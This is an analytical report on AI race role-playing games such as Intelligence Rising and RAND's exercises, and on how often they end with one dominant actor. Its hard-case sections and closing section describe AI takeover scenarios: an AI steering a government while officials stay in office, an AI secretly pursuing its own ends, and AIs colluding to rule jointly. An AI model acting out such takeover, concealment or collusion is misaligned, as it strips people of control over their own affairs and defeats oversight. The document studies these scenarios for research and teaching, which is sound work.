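# How often strategy games about AI races end with one dominant actor

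## AI race games and the kinds of ending they can have

AI race games are role-playing exercises about the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence. Participants take the parts of governments and technology companies, and in some versions of AI systems too, and make the decisions they think those actors would make as the technology improves. The method is older than the subject. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, point to games about nuclear catastrophe in the 1960s. Their own game, Intelligence Rising, grew out of an unstructured role-play that Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Page and Shahar Avin, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, first tried in July 2017. Universities, think tanks and governments now run such exercises. The American research organisation RAND alone has held hundreds of simulations, according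 to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

Some AI race games end with one actor in command of all the others. How often this happens depends partly on what counts as an ending, an actor and command.

### How a tabletop exercise works

Most AI race games are tabletop exercises, in which people act as decision-makers and a facilitator determines what follows from their choices. A run, meaning one complete game played by one group, begins with the facilitator describing the state of the world. Each team confers, may bargain with other teams, and commits to a few actions. The facilitator then works out and announces the results, and the next round starts from the changed world. The run continues for a handful of rounds, until something decisive happens or time runs out.

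Adjudication, or deciding what an action brings about, is the most important step for a game's ending. Suppose the team playing China tries to steal an American company's most advanced model. Nobody at the table knows whether the theft would succeed, but the game cannot go on without an answer. The facilitator may apply a rule, roll dice or make a judgement. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and a five or a six means success, according to the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*.

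Some exercises assign adjudication to a separate person or group, which wargamers call a white cell. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this helps when players might doubt the facilitator's fairness. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, warn that people outside the play then drive the story along with the players, and in the worst case steer it towards a result the sponsor wanted from the start. The same worry applies to a lone facilitator. An ending always depends partly on the players and partly on what the adjudicator believes about theft, war or the speed of AI research.

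Tabletop exercises fall between decision games and full-scale wargames in size and length. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why. Often no one adjudicates, because the answers are used only for discussion. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare, with a large staff of adjudicators and note-takers. Organisers use these labels loosely, so it is safer to classify an exercise by how it is run than by its label.

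### Three designs

In a game played through to an outcome, every choice the teams make helps shape the final state of the world, and play continues until someone wins, everyone loses or the session ends. Intelligence Rising works this way, and so do the exercises run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose games let a participant play the AI systems.

A crisis discussion stops much sooner, before anyone acts on the advice it produces. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants play senior American officials who learn of an emergency and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with a simulated committee of the National Security Council. Rich Girven of RAND describes the format as a modified tabletop lasting two hours, which brings it close to a decision game. The newest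 report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), covers 26 games about economic disruption. These games produced a list of issues, capabilities and recommendations, and nobody could win or lose them.

In other exercises, the organisers script the turning point in advance. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one such exercise. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company had crossed a threshold which it claimed was AGI, and that it wanted government support. The players' advice in the first turn could not have caused or prevented this. *Two Moonshots* also stops at a recommendation,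 so an exercise can combine scripting with an early stop. Scripted events can also occur in games that continue until someone wins. There they are more likely to mislead anyone counting outcomes, because a script that gives one side the lead strongly influences who wins.

Only games played through to an outcome belong in a count of endings, because other games enlarge the total without adding endings. For example, Intelligence Rising's published record covers 43 games, and Girven counted 52 runs of RAND's scenarios by October 2025. Pooling the two sets and entering the RAND runs as games without a winner would bring the total to 95 and cut any share of single-actor endings calculated from the 43 games by more than half.

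### Who runs them, and for what

Organisers run these games for different purposes. Intelligence Rising came out of academic research on catastrophic risk, and its developers use it mainly for teaching. RAND aims its sessions at policymakers, industry leaders and foreign partners who may have to respond to a real crisis. Governments also take part. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and its *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on that exercise.

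Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, sorted the games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. Alternative conditions games compare how people decide in different circumstances. In innovation games, participants look for options outside current practice. Evaluation games measure participants' actions against a standard, for instance whether a team playing a regulator followed a published emergency plan.

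Of Bartels's four types, RAND's crisis discussions best fit system exploration, with some innovation, because their reports record what informed people thought was at stake and what they would want to be able to do. Intelligence Rising does not fit any type squarely, because all four involve collecting data and it is a teaching game, which can succeed without doing so. Its developers still argue that the freedom it gives players makes it useful for exploring plausible futures.

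The meaning of a tally of endings depends on the type of game. In a system exploration game, a high share of single-actor endings would show that the players and the adjudicator find dominance plausible. Learning what makes dominance more or less likely would require an alternative conditions game, which is run many times under the same rules but with different starting conditions. For example, the United States and China could start level in half the runs, and one of them could start a year ahead in the other half. Goldblum and Reddie did something like this for nuclear weapons. They and their colleagues built SIGNAL, a game in which researchers could change players' starting capability cards and keep everything else the same. They found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Goldblum and Reddie argue that without such a comparison, a single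 game shows one possible future but gives no reason to call it the most likely.

Teaching goals affect game design differently. One stated purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so disasters must be possible during play. A striking ending is memorable whether or not it is typical. In an essay on military education, Bartels warns that the experience of playing a role-playing game can firmly impress the wrong lessons on players.

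### Five endings and a rule for telling them apart

Game reports describe their endings in whatever words suited the session, so comparing the endings requires categories that do not overlap. The five categories below cover every run that people played to the end. Each run belongs to the first category on the list that fits it.

1. Catastrophe without a victor: war, social collapse or extinction has destroyed the power of all the contestants, and no one, human or AI, remains in a position to dominate.
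2. Single-actor ending: one company, state, bloc or AI system can impose its will on all the others, even if they resist together. Writers on the subject also call this a unipolar outcome. A bloc here means a state and the companies that act with it as one player in practice.
3. Agreement ending: a treaty or joint project settles the contest, and the main rivals have accepted it and are keeping it when play stops.
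4. Several-actor ending, or multipolar outcome: two or more independent actors hold comparable power, and the balance between them looks set to last.
5. Unresolved: play stops while the contest could still go any of these ways.

An AI takeover is a single-actor ending in which no human controls the dominant actor, which is an AI system or a group of AI systems acting as one.

A tie can fall under either of the last two endings on the list. The run is unresolved if time runs out with two teams level and the most powerful AI still a round or two away, because the race is not over. It has a several-actor ending if both teams have powerful AI and are still level. A run whose ending nobody wrote down is missing from the data, and calling it unresolved would treat a gap in the notes as a result.

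A game's own scoring may not match these categories. According to the slides for Intelligence Rising, everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures. The first looks like a catastrophe without a victor. The second could be either that or an AI takeover, so knowing that everyone lost isn't enough to classify the run. It is a catastrophe without a victor if the system causes a disaster and perishes with everyone else, and a takeover, with the AI as victor, if the system survives and directs what happens next.

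### From the singleton to the decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to shape the current idea that advanced technology might leave one actor on top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long movement from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nations and international bodies.

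A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human). It might even be a moral code, if the code spread everywhere and people had reason to enforce it on one another. Singletons can be benign, and all of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But they share the danger that a bad singleton has no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

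The singleton is therefore a broader category than the single-actor ending. Bostrom's world republic might come about by consent, with every former rival voting in it, which would be an agreement in the scheme above. The two categories overlap when an agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then uses its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up, a route Bostrom also describes.

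In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave that lead its usual name, decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, quotes him as meaning enough technological advantage "to achieve complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter condition, that the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The two definitions can give different results when a rival has a deterrent. For example, a state's AI might give it overwhelming economic and military strength while a rival keeps nuclear missiles on submarines that the state cannot find. If the rival can be expected to give way under pressure, the state may meet the looser definition, but it does not meet the stricter one as long as the rival could still launch the missiles. For classifying endings,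 it seems workable to take a middle course and define a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. A facilitator who thinks that a rival's deterrent would hold should not record one.

An actor can also have the advantage without using it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one use, forcibly stopping all other AI programmes. If the holder declined to do this, the ending would still be single-actor, because the definition depends on what an actor can impose, but no singleton would exist until the holder began to govern.

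### Why finishing first is not enough

In Bostrom's argument, reaching AGI first does not guarantee winning, though game reports, like news reports, easily equate the two. As *Don't Fear the Reaper* reconstructs the argument, machine intelligence is not very hard to improve, so a system that works on itself sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapidly accelerating rise in its abilities. The system gets so far ahead of all others that it gains a decisive strategic advantage and then determines the future. Each step depends on the system's intelligence relative to its rivals. If improvement is slow, or if a rival starts its own explosion a few weeks later, the first system may never get far enough ahead.

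Bostrom argues that the leader secures permanent control by disabling the competing projects. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) counters that a power with superintelligence may not gain a large enough advantage to do this, and that none of the arguments for single-AI dominance makes it certain. Part of the dispute concerns motive. Bostrom allowed that a human organisation with a decisive advantage might hold back because its ambitions are limited, it is unsure of its position, or its members cannot act together. He thought these factors would restrain an AI less. If he is right, an AI is more likely to establish a singleton than a government with the same lead.

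To dominate, the first finisher must also keep its lead despite rivals' efforts to catch up, including by theft, turn better AI into power over people who do not want to obey, and control its own system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats much of this as unsettled, including which weapons and capabilities would be decisive, how intelligent the AI would have to be, and whether mass persuasion could replace force. The paper opposes racing for such an advantage, and its objection is directly relevant to games. It argues that an advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, so the country that builds it may not end up with the advantage.

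Players in *Two Moonshots* also disagreed about whether being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and those who expected one favoured a more aggressive American response. A group's belief about first-mover advantage can therefore affect how hard it races before any adjudicator has ruled on whether the belief is true.

Intelligence Rising, as its slides describe it, reduces all this to a score. Each team has four powers (hard, soft, cyber and budget), and a team wins if it leads the next-highest team by three points in any one of them for a full turn. The full-turn requirement is sensible because the lead has to last, but leading the nearest competitor by three points in one power falls short of being able to impose one's will on everyone at once. The slides also list safely developing a transformative technology as a win, without specifying what the other teams can still do. A team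 can therefore win in a world that would be several-actor under the scheme above.

### Hard cases

If two American companies build superintelligent systems in the same month and nobody else is close, the ending has several actors when counted by company but only one when counted by bloc, provided that the two companies and the US government act as one player. They do if both companies would obey a government order to pool their systems or switch them off. If one would refuse, or would use its system against the other, the ending has several actors on either count, even though both companies are American.

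A treaty that creates one joint project with a monopoly on advanced AI produces a singleton by Bostrom's definition, or something close to one. It is also an agreement ending if the rivals keep to it, because no single member can impose its will on the others. But if the computers are in one member's territory and that member could expel its partners and continue alone, it already dominates them, and the ending is single-actor despite the treaty. If one side is secretly breaking the pact when play stops, the rivals are not keeping to it, and the run is classified by the actual distribution of power.

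An AI takeover can leave officials in office. An example is a president who signs what an AI adviser drafts, in a country whose armed forces, banks and news all run through that adviser, and who could not remove it if she tried. Bostrom anticipated something like this when he wrote that a superintelligent singleton might make its presence almost undetectable in daily life. This ending is hard to classify because the players may not know it has happened. A team's notes could describe an American victory while the facilitator knows that the American AI has been pursuing its own ends for two rounds. The classification should follow the facilitator's account, and it is doubtful where only the players' account survives.

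Several AIs might strike a bargain and rule jointly. If they merge their aims, for example by building a common successor that all of them serve, they are acting as one and the ending is an AI takeover. If they divide the world and each keeps the means to fight the others, the ending is several-actor. Neither is an agreement ending as long as human governments were among the main rivals and accepted no agreement. A sound record would also note whether people still hold control, since "several-actor" could otherwise be mistaken for a balance among nations.

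In the last case, which barely involves AI, a state cripples its rivals' networks and data centres before anyone has built a very powerful system. The Intelligence Rising slides allow for a victory like this, because a lasting lead in cyber power alone is enough. The classification depends on whether the victim could still resist. A country that has lost its data centres but kept its army and nuclear weapons is behind in the race but can still resist, so the run is unresolved unless the attack has achieved more than that. If the attacker can dictate terms, the ending is single-actor. Such an ending is some evidence about cyberattacks in a contest over AI but very little about how powerful AI affects the balance of power, so the record should include a separate entry for the route to dominance.

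### Ten invented endings

The table uses made-up results to show how much the choice of unit can matter. Counting by company means asking whether a single developer holds the advantage alone, while counting by bloc means treating a state and the companies that act with it as one actor.

| Invented ending | Counted by company | Counted by bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One American company, backed by Washington, dominates all rivals | Single-actor | Single-actor |
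| 2. One Chinese company, backed by Beijing, dominates all rivals | Single-actor | Single-actor |
| 3. Two American companies finish together under Washington's direction, far ahead of the rest | Several-actor | Single-actor |
| 4. Three Chinese companies do the same under Beijing's direction | Several-actor | Single-actor |
| 5. An American and a Chinese company both have powerful AI, and neither can overcome the other | Several-actor | Several-actor |
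| 6. The rivals place all advanced AI in a joint project and keep to the treaty | Agreement | Agreement |
| 7. An AI system openly seizes control | Single-actor (AI takeover) | Single-actor (AI takeover) |
| 8. An AI system controls events while officials stay in office | Single-actor (AI takeover) | Single-actor (AI takeover) |
| 9. A war ruins every side | Catastrophe without a victor | Catastrophe without a victor |
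| 10. Time runs out with the race undecided | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The outcome share is the number of runs that end in a given way divided by the number of runs. For single-actor endings it comes out like this:

| Unit | AI takeovers left out | AI takeovers included |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Bloc | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The same ten games support a claim that one actor rarely wins and a claim that one actor usually does.

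The share also depends on which runs are in the denominator. "Left out" in the table means that AI takeovers stay among the ten runs but do not count as single-actor endings. An analyst interested only in contests that humans won or drew might remove endings 7 and 8 entirely, which would make the share by bloc 4 of 8, or 50%. Another might drop the unresolved game because it has no result. If AI takeovers count as single-actor endings, the share by bloc is then 6 of 9, or 67%. Someone counting Bostrom's singletons would also include the joint project, for a share of 7 of 9, or 78%.

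Matching figures can also mislead, because they may count different games. The table of shares contains 40% twice. An analyst who counts companies and includes AI takeovers reaches 40% with endings 1, 2, 7 and 8, while one who counts blocs and excludes AI takeovers reaches it with endings 1 to 4. The two would disagree about four of the ten games.

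## Intelligence Rising: the rules, and how 43 games ended

Intelligence Rising has the largest published record of AI race games played through to an outcome, so it is the natural place to look for how often one actor ends up dominant. The record covers 43 games and draws on the notes and memories of three facilitators, who describe the endings in words such as "often" and "few". How much readers can infer about dominance from those words depends on what players could do in a turn, what counted as winning, and how much the facilitator decided.

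### From free-form play to fixed rules

The game grew out of a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Shahar Avin is a researcher at CSER.

For the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the exercise without fixed rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Players took roles in governments, companies, campaign groups or bodies such as the UN, and could try anything they had time for. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. In one game, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It finished in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and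 confirmed reports of AGI. Social services such as a universal basic income kept the public mostly content. Sources within the story disagreed about whether the system was safe, with confidence ranging from 25% to 75%. Free-form games had no formal victory conditions, so they could end like this without a clear winner.

In September 2019 the designers turned the exercise into a structured tabletop game during a five-day workshop in Oxford. They held a second workshop in February 2020 and began testing an online version that April, after the pandemic had made meetings impossible. The online version introduced formal conditions for winning and losing. All 43 recorded games used it, although some groups met in person again from 2022 and played on laptops and phones.

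Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity registered in November 2022, now runs the game. It had an income of about £232,000 in the year to April 2024, according to *TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY*, its entry in the Charity Commission's register.

### One turn

A standard game has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. In earlier, free-form games, the designers also tried actors that had neither advanced AI research nor authority over it. These actors had few useful moves and rarely made much difference to the outcome, which is the designers' main argument for having so few teams.

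A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. It begins with negotiation, in which teams can trade promises, share plans or lie. Each team then commits to two policy actions and a research plan without knowing what the others have chosen.

Policy actions are open-ended. A team can propose a treaty, blockade Taiwan, bribe a rival's engineers or buy a university, and the facilitator works out what follows. A team gets only two actions a turn, so an American government that spends one on re-election and the other on a naval crisis has none left for AI safety. At least one action must be public, according to the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. The team can keep the other secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately.

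Four scores limit what a team can do. A team uses hard power for military action. It uses soft power to shape public opinion, attract researchers and promote legislation, and cyber power to hack and to defend against hacking. It can spend its budget to increase the other three scores.

Research requires a separate resource called AI talent, which covers researchers, data and computing power. Each turn, a team must assign all its talent, either to basic research or to products and capabilities, and may do so in secret. In the first structured version, each unit of talent gave one die. If a five or a six counts as a success and one success is enough, a team with one unit has a one-in-three chance, and a team with four has a chance of about 80%. A rival can therefore badly damage a research programme by poaching or killing its staff.

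Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries unlock which others. The tree has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world, and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has levels, and discoveries bring rewards. In the slides, a general language model at the first level brings a point of talent, a product based on it brings a point of budget, and automated propaganda brings a point of soft power. A breakthrough can therefore bring in talent that makes the next one more likely, which favours whoever leads.

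The fourth and highest level leads to radically transformative AI, comparable in its effects to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This can be either AGI, here meaning a single system that pursues goals of its own accord, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a broad collection of AI services that together offer similar abilities. The designers made progress up the tree faster than their own median forecasts so that players would take rapid change seriously. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that by 2024 this faster schedule had turned out to be surprisingly accurate.

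New technologies also create "concerns", such as unemployment or disinformation, which reduce global stability unless someone deals with them. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and, in an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, has fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The United States holds an election every second turn. The facilitator considers the economy, unrest and foreign interference, then rolls a die to decide the result.

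Facilitators rely on their own judgement for much of the adjudication. When an American government tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator requires an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's lawyers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat full nationalisation as acceptable in China and unacceptable in the West. They observe that this often gives China an advantage, but the advantage comes partly from their own rulings.

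### The safety roll and the defection check

A team can win by gaining a lasting three-point lead in one of its powers or by safely developing transformative AI. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or someone deploys an unsafe system. When a team deploys its top-level system, a dice roll, called the safety roll, determines whether it is safe. Earlier safety research can improve the odds but can't guarantee a safe result. The facilitators did not all handle the roll in the same way.

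When several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending for everyone. A game that seems headed for a balance of power can therefore easily end in disaster at the last roll. If, for illustration, each system had a 70% chance of being safe and the rolls were independent, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 70% with one developer, 49% with two and 34% with three.

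Treaties have their own optional test, the defection check. After the parties sign, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or cheat. How easily a team can cheat depends on how much effort the parties put into verification. Teams may therefore believe they have an agreement when the facilitator knows they do not.

### One game from treaty to world government

An online game between teams playing the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent shows how these rules work together. The player running China had played before and put large resources into secret cyber operations from the first turn. The early dice rolls failed, but the investment kept adding to China's cyber power.

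The American team wanted a treaty, and after six years of game time the four teams agreed to halt most research into new capabilities, concentrate on safety, and police their own companies. They called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they negotiated it. It had no arbiter, and companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI, continued their research. While redrafting the text under time pressure, China's player left out a promise not to hack, which would have reduced China's cyber power by one point, and the Americans signed without noticing.

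China then came close to winning on cyber power alone. To prevent this, the American team told Alphabet that it would ignore research into autonomous cyber weapons, which the treaty banned. Alphabet went further and researched human-level decision-making, which put AGI within reach. It did this publicly because its player had not understood how secret actions worked.

China responded with a cyberattack on Alphabet's servers and a military attack on its headquarters in California. Alphabet tried to build AGI with its one remaining unit of talent and failed. The American team offered to submit to a Chinese-led coalition, but the necessary bill failed in Congress on a dice roll. The president, a populist who had won office amid the uproar, ordered nuclear strikes on China. The strikes did not destroy China's cyber forces, which were too widely dispersed, and the coalition gained a decisive strategic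 advantage. China then chose to develop CAIS, spent years checking that it was safe, passed a final roll on a ten-sided die, and used the system to establish communist rule over the world.

This game had a single-actor ending, with China as the dominant bloc. China became dominant through cyber power first and then AI. The game also included a treaty, a defection and an attack on the leader in AI, so a tally of reports of such events would count it several times.

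The ending also depended heavily on accidents. If Alphabet's player had known how to keep the research secret, China might have learned of it too late. The facilitator later thought that the company could plausibly have hidden the project and that a dice roll should have decided whether it did, but the player's move had caught him off guard. He also called this the most entertaining game he had run since the games went online, so it is a poor guide to the typical game.

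### Three facilitators and their players

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and add up to almost 200 hours of play, or about four and a half hours each. Avin facilitated 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15. The total exceeds 43 because, according to the appended list of games, they shared the work in ten of them. In each of the other 33, only one of the three saw how the game ended.

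Most of the players already cared about the subject. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which pays close attention to AI risk, with 20 to 60 people in each. The remaining 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people:

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
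| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Britain hosted 21 games and the United States 7, and 8 were entirely remote. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. At most 4 games had no one with expert knowledge. This expertise probably made individual moves more realistic, but it included little experience of government, especially China's. Players came mainly from Europe and North America and were more comfortable in Western roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players struggled to switch from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

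After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events, including those in the end stage, and ranking the presence of eleven themes such as espionage and agreements. Facilitators completed 17 forms, covering 40% of the games. They also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games, but for many games they must have relied on memory.

Alexander Saeri, the only author of the study who had not facilitated any games, organised the recollections. He gave each of the three facilitators a document of their own forms to refresh their memory. They separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recur, and how their own views had changed. They then put their answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into clusters together and discussed what each cluster showed.

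This was a reasonable way to collect lessons from a teaching game but a poor way to measure frequencies, because none of the three questions asked how many games ended in each way. A storyline was also more likely to make the list if it was dramatic or if all three facilitators remembered something like it. The facilitators had been comparing notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent accounts would be. They acknowledge this, and add that they may have pushed the games in particular directions as designers, facilitators and authors, and that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

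### What the facilitators report about endings

The statements that bear most directly on endings are these, with the facilitators' own words for how often each thing happened:

| Event | Reported frequency | Bearing on the ending |
|---|---|---|
| More than one team develops radically transformative AI on the final turn | "often" | Several-actor only if the systems are safe and the teams belong to different blocs |
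| A team gains a decisive lead in cyber power and the game ends before anyone reaches the top level | "not frequent" | Single-actor if the others can no longer resist |
| The runner-up bloc attacks to stop the front-runner | "quite a few games" | Could lead to any ending |
| The parties agree to slow down or develop the technology jointly | "few games" | Agreement ending only if they keep to it |
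| Someone defects from such an agreement | "common", and "usually" at least one party | Rules out an agreement ending if the breach continues |
| Someone uses nuclear weapons | "a few games" | Could be a catastrophe without a victor |
| A team delays deployment over an imminent safety concern | never | Leaves safety to the roll |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sum up the first of these as "winners take all rather than winner takes all" and call the result multipolar. This is the closest they come to answering how often one actor dominates. It suggests that a single laboratory did not usually win alone, since they would hardly have chosen that heading if most games had ended that way.

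Still, the games covered by "often" did not all end with several actors. The word describes the position before the safety rolls, and a failed roll can turn a shared finish into a catastrophe or an AI takeover. It also counts teams, and in most games the Chinese government and its company effectively played as one, sitting together and planning their actions jointly without anyone telling them to. If only those two reached the top level, the game would count as a shared finish even though both teams belonged to the same bloc. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe games in which both blocs were able to roll for safety, so some shared finishes did involve both, but they do not report how many. And because a turn covers two years, teams that finish in the same turn could be many months apart.

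It is unclear how many games "often" means. Elsewhere the same authors write "most games", "a large minority" and "almost all games", which suggests that they chose their words with some care and that "often" might mean less than half. But they never define these terms, and a reader could defend any figure from a quarter to three-quarters of the games.

The published account doesn't report how often one team developed a safe system while nobody else had one, which is the most obvious route to dominance. This clearly happened, because the account describes games won by China and games won by the United States, and the values the winning system then spread. It also doesn't report how often either side won or how often the safety roll failed. According to the account, American companies tend to reach the top level first when neither government interferes. Close control of its companies helps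 China, and the games it wins are often ones in which players have reduced the safety risks as far as they could.

### Why leaders get attacked and treaties fail

Early in a game, teams use cyber power mostly for espionage and sabotage. Later it is often decisive, usually because a team steals the AI leader's secrets. Late in the game, different blocs surprisingly often lead in cyber power and in AI research, and a theft on the final turn can wipe out a lead that took the whole session to build. The facilitators list such thefts among the most common events in their games, which helps explain why more than one team reaches the top level. Theft makes a single-actor ending less likely unless the thief already dominates in some other way.

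A losing bloc can also use hard power to stop the leader. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories because it needed computing power. This set Western companies back and sometimes helped China, if it could restart production. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that fighting over Taiwan slows AI progress and usually doesn't decide the game.

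Players who attack nearly always do so because they fear what the leader will do with the technology. If a state expects its rival's system to bring permanent dominance, war may look less dangerous than waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have often seen thorough safety work wasted because the trailing side started a conflict to stop the other from locking in its power. A widespread belief that one actor will end up dominant can therefore lead to other endings, including ruin for everyone. Over the years, the facilitators have become more worried about such a war. Although they are committed to Western values, they have also become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western states keep their autonomy.

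A treaty guaranteeing that autonomy would remove part of the motive for attack, but it would be hard to make binding. China could promise to let Western states build their own systems if it finished first, then change its mind afterward, when the West might no longer be able to object. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a credible promise would need technical safeguards inside the AI systems and inspectors to confirm they were there, so the two sides would have to cooperate on their most sensitive technology.

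Players usually began to negotiate too late. Races often led to talks near the end of the game, which usually failed to produce terms that satisfied both states. Hasty agreements often broke down into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. American elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican also usually disrupted existing commitments. Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, that race conditions in general are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

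The few treaties with a good chance of working came from players who recognised the problem early and built up trust and verification over many turns. Even then, a die roll normally decided whether the final system was safe. Avin and colleagues had concluded from the first structured games that cooperation on safety was often necessary for everyone to do well, and that it was easier to establish early. The later games support both conclusions, but players seldom managed such cooperation.

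### Nobody waits at the end

No team in the 43 games chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all games. This is the only exact count in the findings about endings, and it is striking because many players knew about AI risk and argued for safety during the game. In almost every game, at least one actor championed safety. Companies lobbied governments about the dangers, then cut corners as the finish approached or tried to get someone else to pay for the missing research.

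Some players stopped development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS, to allow time for testing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that such pauses often prevented catastrophe, but concede that this caution was perhaps less realistic. Refusing to deploy a finished system is much harder than pausing before the top level if a rival may deploy next turn.

The Chinese team that established its world government in the online game took years to validate its system. By then it had overpowered its rivals and was free to wait, so it hardly faced the same choice as a team still competing with close rivals. If that pattern holds more widely, caution is easier for a dominant actor and rare in a close race. One game cannot establish this, and a dominant actor could just as well hurry.

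### A company that captures the future

Players often resisted the scenario in which a single company becomes so rich that it can effectively "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Players may have been right about how markets work, since rivals, customers and governments all limit what a company can do. Or they may have struggled to imagine something so far from present experience, even though there is a partial precedent in the East India Company, a trading firm that came to dominate much of India in the eighteenth century.

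The games contain some support for both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that chips, money and talent concentrate advanced AI in very few companies, which makes corporate dominance easier to picture. American companies in the game grew until they could fund AI research as well as the government could, or better. The government rarely imposed control on them, and when they entered a partnership with it, they often kept the final decision on deploying the most advanced system. But the government kept command of its armed forces in these partnerships, and a company that depends on those forces for protection does not dominate the government.

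The resistance matters for any count, because players are less likely to pursue an outcome they find absurd, and a facilitator who senses disbelief may be slower to allow it. A small number of wins by a lone company would therefore be weak evidence that companies cannot win, since it could equally reflect what these players were prepared to believe.

The companies that teams play are large and established, and start-ups appear only as occasional shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that small companies were nonetheless producing much of the most innovative AI. Microsoft was included largely because it invested in OpenAI in 2019, on the assumption that the partnership would last. A game with OpenAI as an independent team might have ended with more contenders or a different kind of leader.

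### No published tally

Nobody has published a tally of how the 43 games ended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues released their findings as a preprint in October 2024, and the journal version of February 2025 still gives frequencies only in words. The appendix lists each game's date, facilitator, client type, location and whether the client paid, but not its result.

Later sources do not count the endings either. The interview with Axios covers the game's lessons and length. CSER promised a series of publications based on surveys of players before and after the game, observation during play and facilitators' assessments. The journal version also mentions a separate planned study of the players, using surveys and interviews, but it does not seem to have been published. It is meant to measure how the game affects players, so it might not report endings even when it comes out.

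The record also leaves out games that used the "policy tree", because Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded them. The designers added this tree in 2023 to set out ways of governing advanced AI, much as the technology tree sets out research. Ready-made policies might help government players, who often struggled to invent effective ones, and could make agreements more common, but we can't check this using the 43 games.

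The facilitators could still produce a partial tally. Their 17 forms have space to describe how each game ended, and someone who had not run the games could sort those descriptions into categories fixed in advance. Client reports might show how a few of the other 26 games ended. For the rest, the facilitators would have to rely on memories that are now two to six years old.

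## Games in which an AI can win: the AI Futures Project exercises

In Intelligence Rising, a failed dice roll means that the AI is unsafe and the game ends badly. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, a participant plays the AI, and the AI can win. An AI takeover, which counts as a single-actor ending, can therefore develop over several turns while the other players take the AI's advice or bargain with it.

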